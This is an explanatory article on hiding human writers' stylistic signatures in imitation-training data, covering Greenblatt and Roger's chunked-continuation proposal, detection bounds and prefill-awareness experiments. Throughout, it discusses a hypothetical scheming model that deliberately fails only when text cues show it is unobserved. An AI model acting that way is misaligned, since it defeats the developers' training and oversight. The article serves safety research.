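# Masking the stylistic signatures of human demonstrators in training data

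## Imitation training and the marks that human writers leave

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task as people do it, using recorded examples called demonstrations. The people who produce them are called demonstrators. Some AI safety researchers see imitation as a way to get useful work out of a model they do not trust, since a model that reliably does what a conscientious person would have done has little room for deliberate sabotage. But this argument usually depends on the model being unable to tell a human's episode (one complete attempt at a task, such as an answer or a game) from its own, and people leave marks on what they write. Masking is the attempt to hide those marks by changing the episodes or how people and models produce them.

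### Copying people and chasing a reward

Imitation is more common than its name suggests. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that image recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators, though hardly anyone calls this imitation. For language models the usual form is supervised fine-tuning. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers take a question x and a demonstrator's answer y, and adjust the model so that each token of y becomes more probable, given the question and the tokens before it. In the notation of *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), the quantity they minimise is

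L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and the sum runs over all the demonstrations. After a few thousand of these the model's output takes on the format, the phrasing and the general shape of the examples. It takes on their limits too: according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, a model that only imitates can at best become as good as its demonstrator.

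In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of copying demonstrations. A reward function scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The model can therefore find methods that no demonstrator used, including unwanted ways of scoring well. Developers often fine-tune a model on demonstrations before using reinforcement learning, so that its answers are well-formed enough to score.

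For masking, it matters whose text the model is continuing. In reinforcement learning the model continues its own text, but in supervised fine-tuning on human answers, every token before the one it must predict was written by someone else. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) therefore classes supervised fine-tuning as "off-policy". A model trained only to imitate people has not been trained to continue its own partial answers.

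### Why authorship could matter

Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger set out the safety problem in *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*. They pessimistically assume that the model is about as capable as a person or more so, that it is scheming (pursuing its own aims while behaving well wherever misbehaviour would get trained away), and that it knows how its developers train and use it. The developers have a very large set of tasks. They pick 1% at random, ask people to do them, train the model on the results, and let the model do the rest without further supervision.

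If each answer is a single token, say a yes or no on whether some code contains a bug, this works well. The model sees only the task, and the tasks in both groups come from the same pile, so a habit of failing on purpose would show up during training and training would remove it. With long answers there is more to look at:

1. In training, the part of the answer already on the page comes from a person.
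2. In use, that part comes from the model.
3. If the two kinds of text differ noticeably, the model has a cue to which situation it is in. It might, for instance, spot a mistake partway through that no person would have made.
4. Two rules now fit the training data equally well. One is "act like the human always". The other is "act like the human here", where "here" means wherever the text so far looks human-written.
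5. The loss L cannot separate these rules. It contains only the probabilities that the model assigns after human-written text, and there the rules agree exactly.

The training loss doesn't measure how the model continues its own text, so the training curve looks the same whichever rule the model has learned.

This problem has not been observed in deployed models. It would arise only if a model could tell the difference and also had a reason to exploit it. A commenter under the post concedes that neither condition alone would be catastrophic in this setting.

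Evidence from related settings suggests that models tie their behaviour to cues that nobody meant them to learn. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, examined Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those occurrences are in a single set of coding problems. The trained model sometimes responds to formal vocabulary with unrequested code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, deliberately created a more harmful case. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave no harmful answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

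Neither experiment is about authorship. In both, the cue was a topic or a way of asking, and it appeared in the user's prompt rather than in a partly written answer. The models did not need hidden aims to pick it up. Still, the results make step 4 look ordinary, and they make a clean score on the usual tests less reassuring.

### Four kinds of signature

A signature is any statistical regularity in an episode that helps to tell who produced it. Take an invented case. Somebody asks why their bicycle chain slips when they pedal hard. A person who has repaired a lot of bicycles writes:

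> Nine times out of ten its wear. Measure 12 links with a steel ruler, should be 12 inches dead. At 12 1/16 bin the chain, at 12 1/8 the casette's gone as well. Actually first thing, did you just put a new chain on? Then it's the cassette, old ones skip with a new chain. If it's a hub gear I've no idea, never had one apart.

A model writes:

> Chain slippage under load usually means the drivetrain is worn. The first thing to check is the chain, which needs replacing if a wear gauge shows it has stretched significantly. The next is whether the cassette or chainrings have hooked or damaged teeth. If the bicycle has an internally geared hub, the cable tension is also worth checking. If the chain still slips, a professional mechanic may be able to help.

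(The cassette is the stack of sprockets on the rear wheel.)

**Typos and other surface slips** are the easiest to see. A person might drop an apostrophe and spell "cassette" two ways. Language models hardly ever misspell, so *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) uses typo counts in a machine learning conference's reviews as an indirect sign of how many reviewers had used a model. The sign is rough because better spell-checkers would also lower the count. Slips can also be errors of idiom. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a story that a person had written from a model's plot ideas. Claude correctly judged that the prose was human, largely because of phrases like "mistook greatness with size", and that the ideas were a machine's.

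**Phrasing** covers word choice and sentence structure. One writer says "bin the chain" and the other "significant elongation". In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five readers judged whether articles were written by a person or a model, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300. These readers relied on words that models favour, such as "testament" and "crucial", and some noticed that human journalists keep repeating "says" where a model uses "notes" or "explains". Much of the difference is too small for a reader to notice. Scientific prose paraphrased by a model has longer words, fewer function words, more commas and fewer brackets, according to *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026).

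A trained model does not need a list of such features to pick out human text, because it already computes how probable each next token is, and so how surprising a whole text is (usually measured as perplexity). *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that after models are trained to be assistants, their own output is very predictable to them and human text is much less so. Before that training, the two are almost equally predictable. This kind of signature is hard to edit out of demonstrations by hand because no particular word carries it.

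**Pacing** means the length, order and timing of steps. The mechanic asks the most useful question halfway through, after "Actually", because that is when it came to mind. The model goes from part to part and ends by referring the reader elsewhere. If the record also included times, it might show the mechanic stopping for three minutes to measure a chain and the model finishing in a few seconds.

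Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, collected such records for 16 office tasks, with 48 attempts by people and 64 by AI agents of that year. People averaged 981 recorded actions and agents 34, and the agents were at least 88% faster. Part of the gap in actions comes from the recording itself, since one typing action covers a short phrase for a person but can cover a whole file for an agent. This doesn't help anyone who wants to hide authorship, because a quirk of the recording software distinguishes the two sources just as well as a real difference in working habits would.

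**Gaps in knowledge or skill** can be called a competence profile. The mechanic knows the wear limits to a sixteenth of an inch and the trick about new chains, but nothing about hub gears. The model covers hub gears in the same even tone as everything else and never gives a number. Wang and colleagues saw differences on this level too. Their agents wrote programs for nearly every task, including visual design, which people did by eye in ordinary software. Some agents made up data when they could not complete a step.

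Removing some kinds of signature changes the content much more than removing others. Correcting "casette" changes nothing about the advice, but deleting "I've no idea", or filling in a confident paragraph about cable tension, produces a record of something the mechanic would not have said. Masking a competence profile therefore directly reduces imitation fidelity, which is how closely the trained model's behaviour matches what the demonstrators would have done. It could also undermine the reason for copying people, which was that the demonstrators' own judgement was trustworthy.

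### Three ways to hide them

One family of methods changes how the demonstrators write. Greenblatt and Roger suggest that people could make their answers more like an AI's by making the same kinds of mistakes and avoiding kinds of reasoning that the AI cannot imitate well, as long as they are confident that these departures from normal human behaviour are harmless. For example, the mechanic would learn to write "consider consulting a professional mechanic" and perhaps to leave out the sixteenths.

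Another approach lets people write as they like, then uses a language model to rephrase their demonstrations while trying to keep the meaning. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did something close to this with mathematics problems. They kept the trained model's own solutions where these were correct, had wrong ones reworked with guidance, and used the expert's demonstration only when that failed. They wanted steadier training and were not trying to conceal authorship, so the work shows only that developers can move training data towards what a model would write anyway, and that little of the expert's own wording may remain afterwards.

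The remaining family gives human and model episodes a common style. One-way matching changes only the human episodes, so that they resemble the model's. The other option is to change both to a neutral style. For example, every bicycle answer might become a form with fields for the cause, the check and the remedy. These families overlap in practice. A commenter under the Greenblatt and Roger post proposed training a second model to rewrite both human and model text, rewarding it for making the two hard to tell apart. This approach would use a rewriting model to reach a neutral style.

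### Measuring what is left

To compare such methods one needs a number for how distinguishable two sources remain. Let P_H(A) be the probability that a human episode has some property A, such as containing a misspelling, and P_M(A) the probability that a model's episode has it. The total variation distance d is the largest gap that any property produces:

d = max over A of |P_H(A) − P_M(A)|

It is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when some property separates them completely.

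Researchers rarely know d, so they train a classifier, a program that guesses the source of each episode, and report its balanced accuracy: the average of its accuracy on human episodes and its accuracy on the model's. Let A now be the set of episodes that the classifier labels human. It is right about a share P_H(A) of the human episodes and a share 1 − P_M(A) of the model's, so its balanced accuracy is

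½ [P_H(A) + 1 − P_M(A)] = ½ + ½ [P_H(A) − P_M(A)] ≤ ½ + d/2

The best possible classifier picks the A with the widest gap and reaches the limit. When both sources are equally common, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, so the best possible accuracy is 1/2 + d/2. Schnell (2026) expresses the same result in *Who Wrote This?* as a smallest possible error of ½(1 − d). For d = 0.1, the best accuracy is 55%.

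Balancing matters because the sources are seldom equally common. If people wrote 1% of the episodes, a program that always answers "model" is 99% accurate without having learned anything, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. The limit of ½ + d/2 on balanced accuracy holds for any mix. It follows from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics that the two error rates always add up to at least 1 − d. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty et al., 2023) uses the same lemma.

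The formula can also be used to infer a lower bound on d from a classifier's accuracy. If a classifier reaches 75% balanced accuracy, d must be at least 0.5. But we can't conclude anything about d from a classifier that only reaches 50%, since it may be a bad classifier.

A small distance d does not settle the safety question either, because d averages over episodes. Suppose one human episode in ten contains a misspelling, the model never misspells, and the sources otherwise match. Then d is 0.1. A misspelling identifies the author as human with certainty, while its absence lowers the probability of a human author only from 50% to about 47%. This raises only a fairly mild worry about scheming, since the only episodes the model can identify with certainty are those where it would behave well anyway. Suppose instead that one model episode in ten contains a blunder no person would ever make.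 The distance is still 0.1 and the best possible accuracy in telling the sources apart is still 55%, but the model can now identify a tenth of its own episodes with certainty and can therefore rule out any training after them.

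## The Greenblatt and Roger proposal to train on short human-written chunks

In a long answer, a model has thousands of chances to make a mistake that no person would make, so it is hard to avoid making one. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, Roger's 2024 write-up of Greenblatt's ideas, proposes to fix this by having people continue answers that the model began. The training data still contains people's stylistic signatures, but it now includes model-written text too, so the presence of such text no longer shows that an answer won't be used for training.

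### Why single-token answers are safe

With a single-token answer, the model sees only the task, so it can't tell training from use. Greenblatt and Roger consider a case with a billion questions, of which people answer ten million. If the model sometimes fails on purpose, they expect training to remove the habit after a handful of failures. Some evidence for this came from earlier experiments on models that performed badly unless the prompt contained a password. One to four correct demonstrations were mostly enough to fix them, with answers of about a hundred tokens. People leave 99 questions unanswered for each one they answer, so a handful of failures in training means at most a few hundred overall. Greenblatt and Roger estimate a failure rate of around one in ten million.

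This argument covers only deliberate failures. A model less capable than the person will still make unintentional mistakes. A rate of one in ten million still means a hundred bad answers in a billion, so the argument also depends on the post's explicit assumption that a few bad actions can't cause a catastrophe.

### How evidence builds up over a long answer

Longer answers cause trouble because models imitate people imperfectly. Even a model that tries its best can't exactly match the probability that a person would write each word, and recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. In Roger's example, the human-written functions are all exactly 100 lines long. GPT-4 trained on them might often miss that length, but it would easily detect that a finished function has 97 lines.

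Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Before the first word, the probability that an answer belongs to the training set is 1%. Let R be how many times likelier the text so far is to come from the model than from a person. Then

P(training | text) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 R)

With R = 1 this is the original 1%. With R = 1,000 the odds are 1 to 99,000, which is about 0.001%.

This can happen without a single glaring mistake. The ratios of successive passages multiply, so if each 200 words doubled R, it would pass 1,000 after 2,000 words and a million after 4,000. Of the ten million human-written answers, at most 10,000 could have an R of 1,000 or more, and at most ten could reach a million. The training data contains hardly any such text to correct the model on, so the estimate of one failure in ten million becomes less well supported as the answer gets longer.

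Developers could ask people to audit a sample of the model's finished answers, which would catch blatant failures. But auditing relies on people recognising bad answers, and imitation was attractive because people only had to avoid writing them.

### One model per word

There is an exact solution for short answers, which turns a long task back into a series of single-token tasks. For answers of ten words:

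1. People answer 0.1% of the tasks, and a first model learns to predict only the first word.
2. That model writes the first word for another 0.1% of the tasks. People answer these starting from the word it chose, and a second model learns the second word.
3. This goes on until a tenth model has learned the last word from beginnings that the other nine wrote.

When deployed, the ten models write in the same order. Each was trained on the kind of partial answer it will have to continue, including earlier models' mistakes, so the single-token argument applies again at every position. Researchers call this forward training. Greenblatt and Roger estimate that the rate of deliberate failure is at most one in a million for each model and at most one in 100,000 for the whole answer.

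Greenblatt and Roger don't think the proposal works for long answers. If answers have L words and people still do only 1% of the tasks, each model gets 1/L of the examples and there are L models that can fail, so the total failure rate grows with L². By their figures, going from ten words to a thousand multiplies the failure rate by 10,000, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. It would also require training a thousand models one after another.

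### Continuing from the model's own text

The practical version uses one model and longer pieces:

1. People write complete answers to 0.5% of the tasks, and the model trains on them.
2. The model answers some new tasks in full, and the developers cut its answers into chunks of k words.
3. For every possible beginning (no chunks, one chunk, two chunks and so on), a person writes the next k words.
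4. The model trains on these human-written chunks. The updated model then supplies the answers for another round, until people have worked on 1% of the tasks.

In the bicycle example, the mechanic might receive "Chain slippage under load usually means the drivetrain is worn" and continue with "Measure 12 links with a steel ruler, should be 12 inches dead". The model trains on this continuation, but the next beginning that the mechanic receives contains the model's own second chunk instead, so it doesn't mention the ruler.

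A long stretch of model-written text can now occur in training as well as in use. It therefore says very little about which of the two is going on, and only the words since the last chunk boundary still count. Let r be the ratio for those words alone. Half of the human effort went into complete answers, which hardly matter once the text looks like a model's, so the remaining 0.5% sets the odds:

P(training | text) ≈ 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.99 r)

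At each boundary r goes back to 1 and the probability to 0.5%. If 200 words again double the ratio, the end of a chunk looks like this:

| Words so far | Training on complete human answers | Training on human chunks of 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.001% | 0.25% |
| 4,000 | 0.000001% | 0.25% |

The doubling is an invented figure, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Evidence accumulates over the whole answer in the middle column, but never over more than one chunk in the right-hand column.

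All this treats the model that wrote the beginnings and the current model as the same, which is only roughly true, since training has changed the model in between. Greenblatt and Roger conjecture that the failure rate returns to about one in ten million if the process runs for enough rounds to settle and the model can't distinguish its own text from its predecessor's.

The human signature is as strong within a chunk as in a fully human-written answer, and it may be easier to spot. The mechanic's clipped "12 inches dead" stands out more after a model's smooth paragraph than it would if the mechanic had written the whole answer. A fair test would therefore give a classifier both the model-written beginning and the chunk.

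### Choosing the chunk length

To set the chunk length k, developers would train AI models to distinguish human answers from model answers, then choose chunks so short that these classifiers can never do so with much confidence. This is unusually easy to test because the developers know for certain who wrote each example. If the classifiers do badly, poor training is therefore a less likely explanation.

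"Never" is a stricter requirement than low balanced accuracy, because a classifier with low balanced accuracy can still identify a few chunks with high confidence. Suppose a classifier sees equal numbers of human and model chunks and its stated confidence is reliable. If it is 90% sure that a model wrote a chunk, then r = 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the probability of training is about 0.06%. If it is 99.9% sure, r is 999 and the probability falls to 0.0005%.

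Greenblatt and Roger guess that k could be about 200 words for larger versions of 2024's models, but they report no experiment to support this number. They also assume sampling at temperature 1, where each token is drawn with the probability the model assigns it. At lower temperatures the model favours its most likely words, and the text stops resembling a sample of human writing much sooner, so k may have to be much smaller.

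Greenblatt and Roger also guess that their method would cost less than ten times as much as a complete human answer. Rough arithmetic makes this plausible. A 2,000-word answer has ten 200-word chunks. If a person completes the rest of the answer each time and keeps only the next chunk, the total writing is 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 chunks, or 5.5 full answers. For n chunks, the total is (n + 1)/2 full answers, which reaches ten at 3,800 words. People who write only the next chunk would write far less, though they would still have to read everything before it.

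Reading the preceding text could take up most of a writer's time. In *VR-DAgger* (2026), where people controlled a simulated robot hand, a correction that started partway through an attempt took at most 2.3 seconds longer than a demonstration from scratch, but those people saw only two-second snippets chosen by the software. Corrections took about 10 to 12 seconds each this way, against 17 to 21 when the supervisor had to watch whole attempts. Someone who continues an argument on page four has to read more than a snippet of it.

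Chunks could be longer if people wrote more like the model, but Greenblatt and Roger require confidence that each such change is harmless. This condition is important because the model will learn whatever is in the demonstration, and no later step checks it. Leaving out the sixteenths of an inch probably meets that condition, but a made-up paragraph about hub gears would be harder to defend. Similarly, according to an appendix to the post, a few rounds of selecting the human answers that are easiest for models to imitate should be fine, because that gives harmful patterns little opportunity to enter the data, but copying a possibly scheming model after a lot of reinforcement learning is not.

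The condition is easy to check for some data. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a model that operates computer programs and learns partly from recordings of people. A second model added the reasoning and descriptions missing from the recordings, in the same format as the trained model's own attempts, but left every human click and typed value unchanged. Automatic checks removed additions that didn't match the actions. However, comparing the model-written reasoning with the clicks can't establish that it is harmless.

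### The objection that this is an old problem

A commenter under the post pointed out that robotics researchers had known about the problem for years. They call imitating recorded demonstrations behavioural cloning, and its standard weakness is compounding error. For example, a self-driving car may drift slightly towards the verge, into a position that no demonstrator drove in, and steer worse from there.

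Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the classic bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a model errs with probability ε at each step in situations the expert would reach, it can make up to about T²ε mistakes over T steps on its own. With one error in 10,000 over a thousand steps, that is as many as 100 mistakes, whereas multiplying the error rate by the number of steps gives only 0.1. They considered forward training, a known remedy, impractical for long tasks. Their own algorithm, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the model act, records what the expert would have done in each situation the model reached, adds this to all the earlier data and retrains. Under certain assumptions, the number of extra mistakes then grows only as uTε, where u is the most mistakes that one wrong step can add if the expert takes over immediately,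 and ε is now the error rate in the situations the model itself reaches.

The commenter argued that a model can notice it is outside training only because of this same drift, so the safety argument is a reinterpretation of a familiar failure. The authors first replied that DAgger only corrects errors that people can recognise, but then withdrew this and agreed that their method was "basically just a slight tweak of DAgger". Roger added notes to the post saying that both techniques were already known and that the main novelty was using them against scheming.

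The concession seems right about the procedure, since the two nearly coincide when k = 1. It goes a little too far about the guarantee, because DAgger's bound limits the total loss from departures from the expert and would allow a rare but deliberate failure as readily as a clumsy phrase. The proposal also adds a constraint on k. In ordinary imitation learning, the commenter noted, the length of these stretches trades speed against how closely the model matches the expert. In the safety setting, the stretches must also be too short for a classifier to recognise.

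Newer theory makes the old bound look less inevitable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that with the loss L that language models use, error need not grow with length if the model can represent the expert exactly. In that case, chunks would have little to fix, and without further assumptions, consulting the expert during the model's own attempts brings no improvement. But Greenblatt and Roger assume that imitation stays imperfect. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) showed that when the model can't represent its target, errors do grow with length. In the worst case, they grow at least in proportion to length for every training objective that adds up losses token by token, including those that consult an expert along the way. Chunks may therefore slow the drift, but this result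 gives no reason to think that they stop it.

### Experts who take over from a model

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on attempts that the model began and an expert continued. They wanted to improve performance, and the expert was usually another model, so their results are relevant to drift but hardly at all to human signatures.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the drift directly in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. They took models already trained on bug fixes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At each turn, they converted the attempt so far into a list of numbers summarising its content, then measured the distance between the models' attempts and Claude's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising. This is what one would expect if long episodes are easier to attribute, although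 the sample was only ten bugs and distance isn't the same as classifier accuracy.

They then let Claude take over at a random turn and finish the task. Their larger model solved 31.2% of a standard set of software bugs before this training. It solved 36.0% after training on 3,000 of Claude's complete attempts, and 39.0% after training on a mixture of 961 complete attempts and 961 takeovers. The gain nearly vanished when they also trained the model on its own part of the attempts, which fits the proposal's choice to train only on the expert's words. Unlike in the proposal, the expert continued to the end of the task, so a long stretch of expert text followed each switch.

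Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, came closer to training on short chunks. A teacher model supplied the next step at every turn, whichever model had taken the previous one. Their larger trained model solved 29.8% of the bugs, compared with 23.4% after plain imitation and 27.3% when the teacher took over once and finished. They also measured how far the smaller model's word probabilities were from the teacher's on text the smaller model had written, a gap that the ordinary loss does not capture. Under plain imitation, this gap fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 with further training. With the teacher's steps mixed in, it stayed near 0.10.

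The method helps only where drift is the problem. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), DAgger left accuracy at 0% on two animal-tracking tasks that were too hard for the model.

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a method in which human annotators continue from what the model has done, again for a model that operates computers. At each step, the current model proposes actions with its reasoning, and an annotator accepts one or replaces it with something better. The training data therefore covers beginnings that the model actually produces. But an accepted step is still the model's text, and the annotator has to notice when a proposal is bad, so the method gives up the main advantage of imitation.

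Robot operators usually take over only when something is about to go wrong. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), operators could first rewind the robot by up to five seconds, to a point before the error had grown, and the software then blended the robot's last command into theirs over two seconds to avoid a jerk. This blending smooths the kind of abrupt transition that would also reveal a change of author in text. Takeovers like these would still be too selective for the safety argument, because they leave out model-written beginnings that look fine. Results from robotics may also overstate the benefit for text. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) reports that errors can grow exponentially with length in continuous movement, but at most polynomially when a model chooses among tokens.

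An expert can also struggle to continue from a bad beginning. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) therefore has the teacher model restart from the last sound step of a student's reasoning. The training example keeps the student's wrong turn, followed by a word such as "However" and then the teacher's correction. A mechanic given a confident paragraph about the wrong part of the bicycle would probably do much the same and write "Actually, ignore that". This would be an honest continuation, but the mechanic would never write it in an answer of their own, and a classifier would soon learn to detect it.

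## Tests of whether language models recognise text they did not write

A separate classifier is only a proxy for the trained model because it lacks the model's own predictions of what it would have written. The experiments closest to a direct test insert text into a model's answer (prefilling) and check whether the model detects the insertion or behaves differently. Most of the inserted text came from models rather than people, so the results apply only partly to human demonstrations.

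### Opinions slipped into a model's answers

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, needed harmless inserted text, because a model's refusal to continue "I want to take over the world because" may reflect only its safety training. They had GPT-5 write 1,527 low-stakes questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They put seven rewordings of each question to every model and, for each model, kept the questions on which it chose the same option all seven times. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

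They inserted text in three places:

1. the start of the model's reasoning, cut off mid-sentence
2. roughly the first 25 words of its answer
3. a complete earlier answer, after which the user asks for a final choice.

The text was an argument either for or against the model's usual choice. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for arguments against it.

The study scores detection and resistance separately. To test detection, it asks the model afterwards whether all the earlier text was its own, and the model must answer without reasoning first. An answer of "not me" counts as detection. Resistance means that the model's final choice departs from the inserted position, regardless of its answer about authorship.

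Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the inserted reasoning, 35% of the inserted openings and 9% of the inserted earlier answers. It never disowned text it had produced, so its false-positive rate was 0% and its balanced accuracy ranged from 55% to 68%. It resisted 49% of the inserted reasoning. Detection and resistance often occurred separately. In 28% of trials with inserted openings, Claude flagged the text but went along with it, and in 28% of trials with inserted earlier answers, it returned to its usual choice without flagging anything. Four of the eight models tested, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, detected almost nothing.

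How bad would such rates be for the safety argument? Suppose they held for human demonstrations, and people wrote 1% of all episodes, as in Greenblatt and Roger's proposal. Claude answers "me" to all of its own text and to about 65% of the foreign text. After a "me", the probability that the episode belongs to the training set is

0.01 × 0.65 / (0.01 × 0.65 + 0.99) ≈ 0.65%

This is barely below the initial 1%. A "not me" answer would identify training with near certainty, but the model would behave well in training anyway.

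When Wang and colleagues let Claude reason before answering, or described how prefilling works and what to look for, Claude detected more of the inserted reasoning, up to 95%. At that rate, the same calculation gives about 0.05%, a twentieth of the original probability. A warning at the start of the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. Detection fell when Claude was asked only whether it had written every word, with no mention of insertion. Greenblatt and Roger assume a model that already knows how its developers train it, so the higher figures are more relevant to their argument.

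### Style and accidental cues

In the main results, the tested model had written the inserted text itself, under a different prompt that told it to argue for a given side, so the text Claude flagged as not its own was in fact its own. To isolate style, Wang and colleagues had four other models reword these passages while keeping the arguments and the approximate length. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, by 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a 10% chance of detection to 34%. Gemini 3 Flash showed no such effect.

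Rewording hardly affected resistance, which depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's usual choice. Disguising the style of a demonstration may therefore stop a model from flagging it without making the model more likely to continue in the same direction.

The reverse experiment is the most encouraging one for masking. The tested model again wrote the text to be inserted, but this time its instructions included five of its own ordinary answers as examples. Researchers call this few-shot imitation. Claude Opus 4.5's detection rates fell almost to nothing:

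| Inserted text | Detected without examples | Detected with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Start of reasoning | 34% | 6% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 0% |
| Earlier answer | 9% | 0% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, detection of inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. One-way matching of human demonstrations would aim for the same result, but the mechanic in the bicycle example would have to change their writing much more than a model copying itself. A few words about board games or bed linen are also unlikely to reveal gaps in knowledge.

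A low detection rate doesn't prove that a model is insensitive to style. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of the passages when another model rewrote them in capital letters, but 96% when it rewrote them in a cutesy internet dialect. The ordinary differences in style had been too small for Gemma to detect.

Some of the cues came from formatting rather than writing. Claude Opus 4.5 cited an odd format in 97% of its explanations for flagging inserted reasoning, mainly the visible marker that opens a reasoning section, which Claude rarely writes for casual questions. For inserted openings, it cited a voice unlike its own in 77% of explanations.

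Tests on longer transcripts used software called Inspect, which stored an identifier with each of GPT-5.2's messages. When Inspect reloaded the messages, it sometimes added the identifier to the end of the text as a string of encoded characters. The transcript viewer didn't show the string, but the tested model received it. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the string as evidence that it had not written the messages, on the grounds that it would not put hidden tracking data into a reply. Removing the strings changed Claude's rate of attribution by 24 percentage points on chat transcripts, and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on software tasks.

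Masking demonstrations carries the same risk, since human and model answers usually reach the training set through different software. Developers can rule this out only by comparing the answers in the exact form the model receives, because the version on their screens may omit parts of that input.

Success is another misleading cue. GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the work in it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had passed its test, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) also found that models partly judge authorship by quality. A demonstration with a clumsy mistake might therefore look foreign to a model regardless of its style. Correcting the mistake would remove that cue but make imitation of the demonstrator somewhat less faithful.

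### Spotting the turn that doesn't belong

In the tests on longer transcripts, each model read different material, so their scores were hard to compare. Wang and colleagues therefore gave 14 models the same 198 conversations from two older public datasets, OASST1 and HH-RLHF. In some copies, they replaced one of the assistant's turns with text from another model. The tested model then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that this turn came from a different source than the assistant's other turns.

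Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen replaced turn gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen original one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy would also depend on the rating above which a turn counts as suspicious, so an AUROC of 0.80 doesn't mean 80% accuracy. For a total variation distance d, AUROC can be at most 1 − (1 − d)²/2, so a score of 0.80 requires a d of at least about 0.36.

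The task tested whether Claude could notice that one turn didn't match its neighbours, not whether it could recognise its own writing. The datasets date from 2022 and 2023, before any of the tested models existed, so the tested model hadn't written the original turns either. In one example, the assistant had been brief and casual, and the replacement turn gave a formal list of resources. Noticing such mismatches may be more relevant than self-recognition to the proposal to train on human chunks, where a person's words directly follow a model's.

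Many models lacked this ability. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.34, meaning it usually found the replaced turns less suspicious than the originals. Even the good detectors struggled to identify which sentences were foreign. Attempts at disguise didn't help here, and several models gave slightly higher suspicion ratings to turns that a model had paraphrased or had written when told to imitate another model's style.

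When Wang and colleagues only asked the models to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering. Claude Sonnet 4 did not flag a turn about a software tool in the middle of a conversation about Holocaust denial, although it rated that turn 100 out of 100 for suspicion when asked.

This is reassuring about ordinary models, which seem to have the ability but not use it. It is much weaker evidence about a scheming model, which would have reason to use what it noticed without mentioning it.

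### How surprise gives foreign text away

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for recognition in a model's predictions instead of its answers to questions. Before each token, the model gives every possible token v a probability p_v. The surprise of the token that then appears is

S = −log p(token)

and the entropy of the prediction is

H = −Σ p_v log p_v

Entropy is the average surprise of the next token when that token is drawn from the model's own probabilities. With natural logarithms, surprise and entropy are both measured in nats.

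Suppose a model has written "the drivetrain is" and gives "worn" a probability of 90% and "knackered" 10%. The surprise is 0.11 nats for "worn" and 2.30 for "knackered", and the entropy is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.33. If the model samples its own words at temperature 1, surprise in such places will average 0.33. If a mechanic writes "knackered" half the time, it will average 1.20. Over a few hundred words, the gap between average surprise and average entropy becomes easy to detect. Text can also stand out by being too predictable, as when someone always writes "worn" and the surprise is only 0.11.

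According to G. and Lindsey, a model's entropy is three to four times lower when it continues its own text than when it continues text it did not write. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web pages, though these texts differ in more than authorship. In a cleaner test, five models answered the same 20 questions, and each then read all the answers in the same format. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The version of Llama without assistant training showed no such gap.

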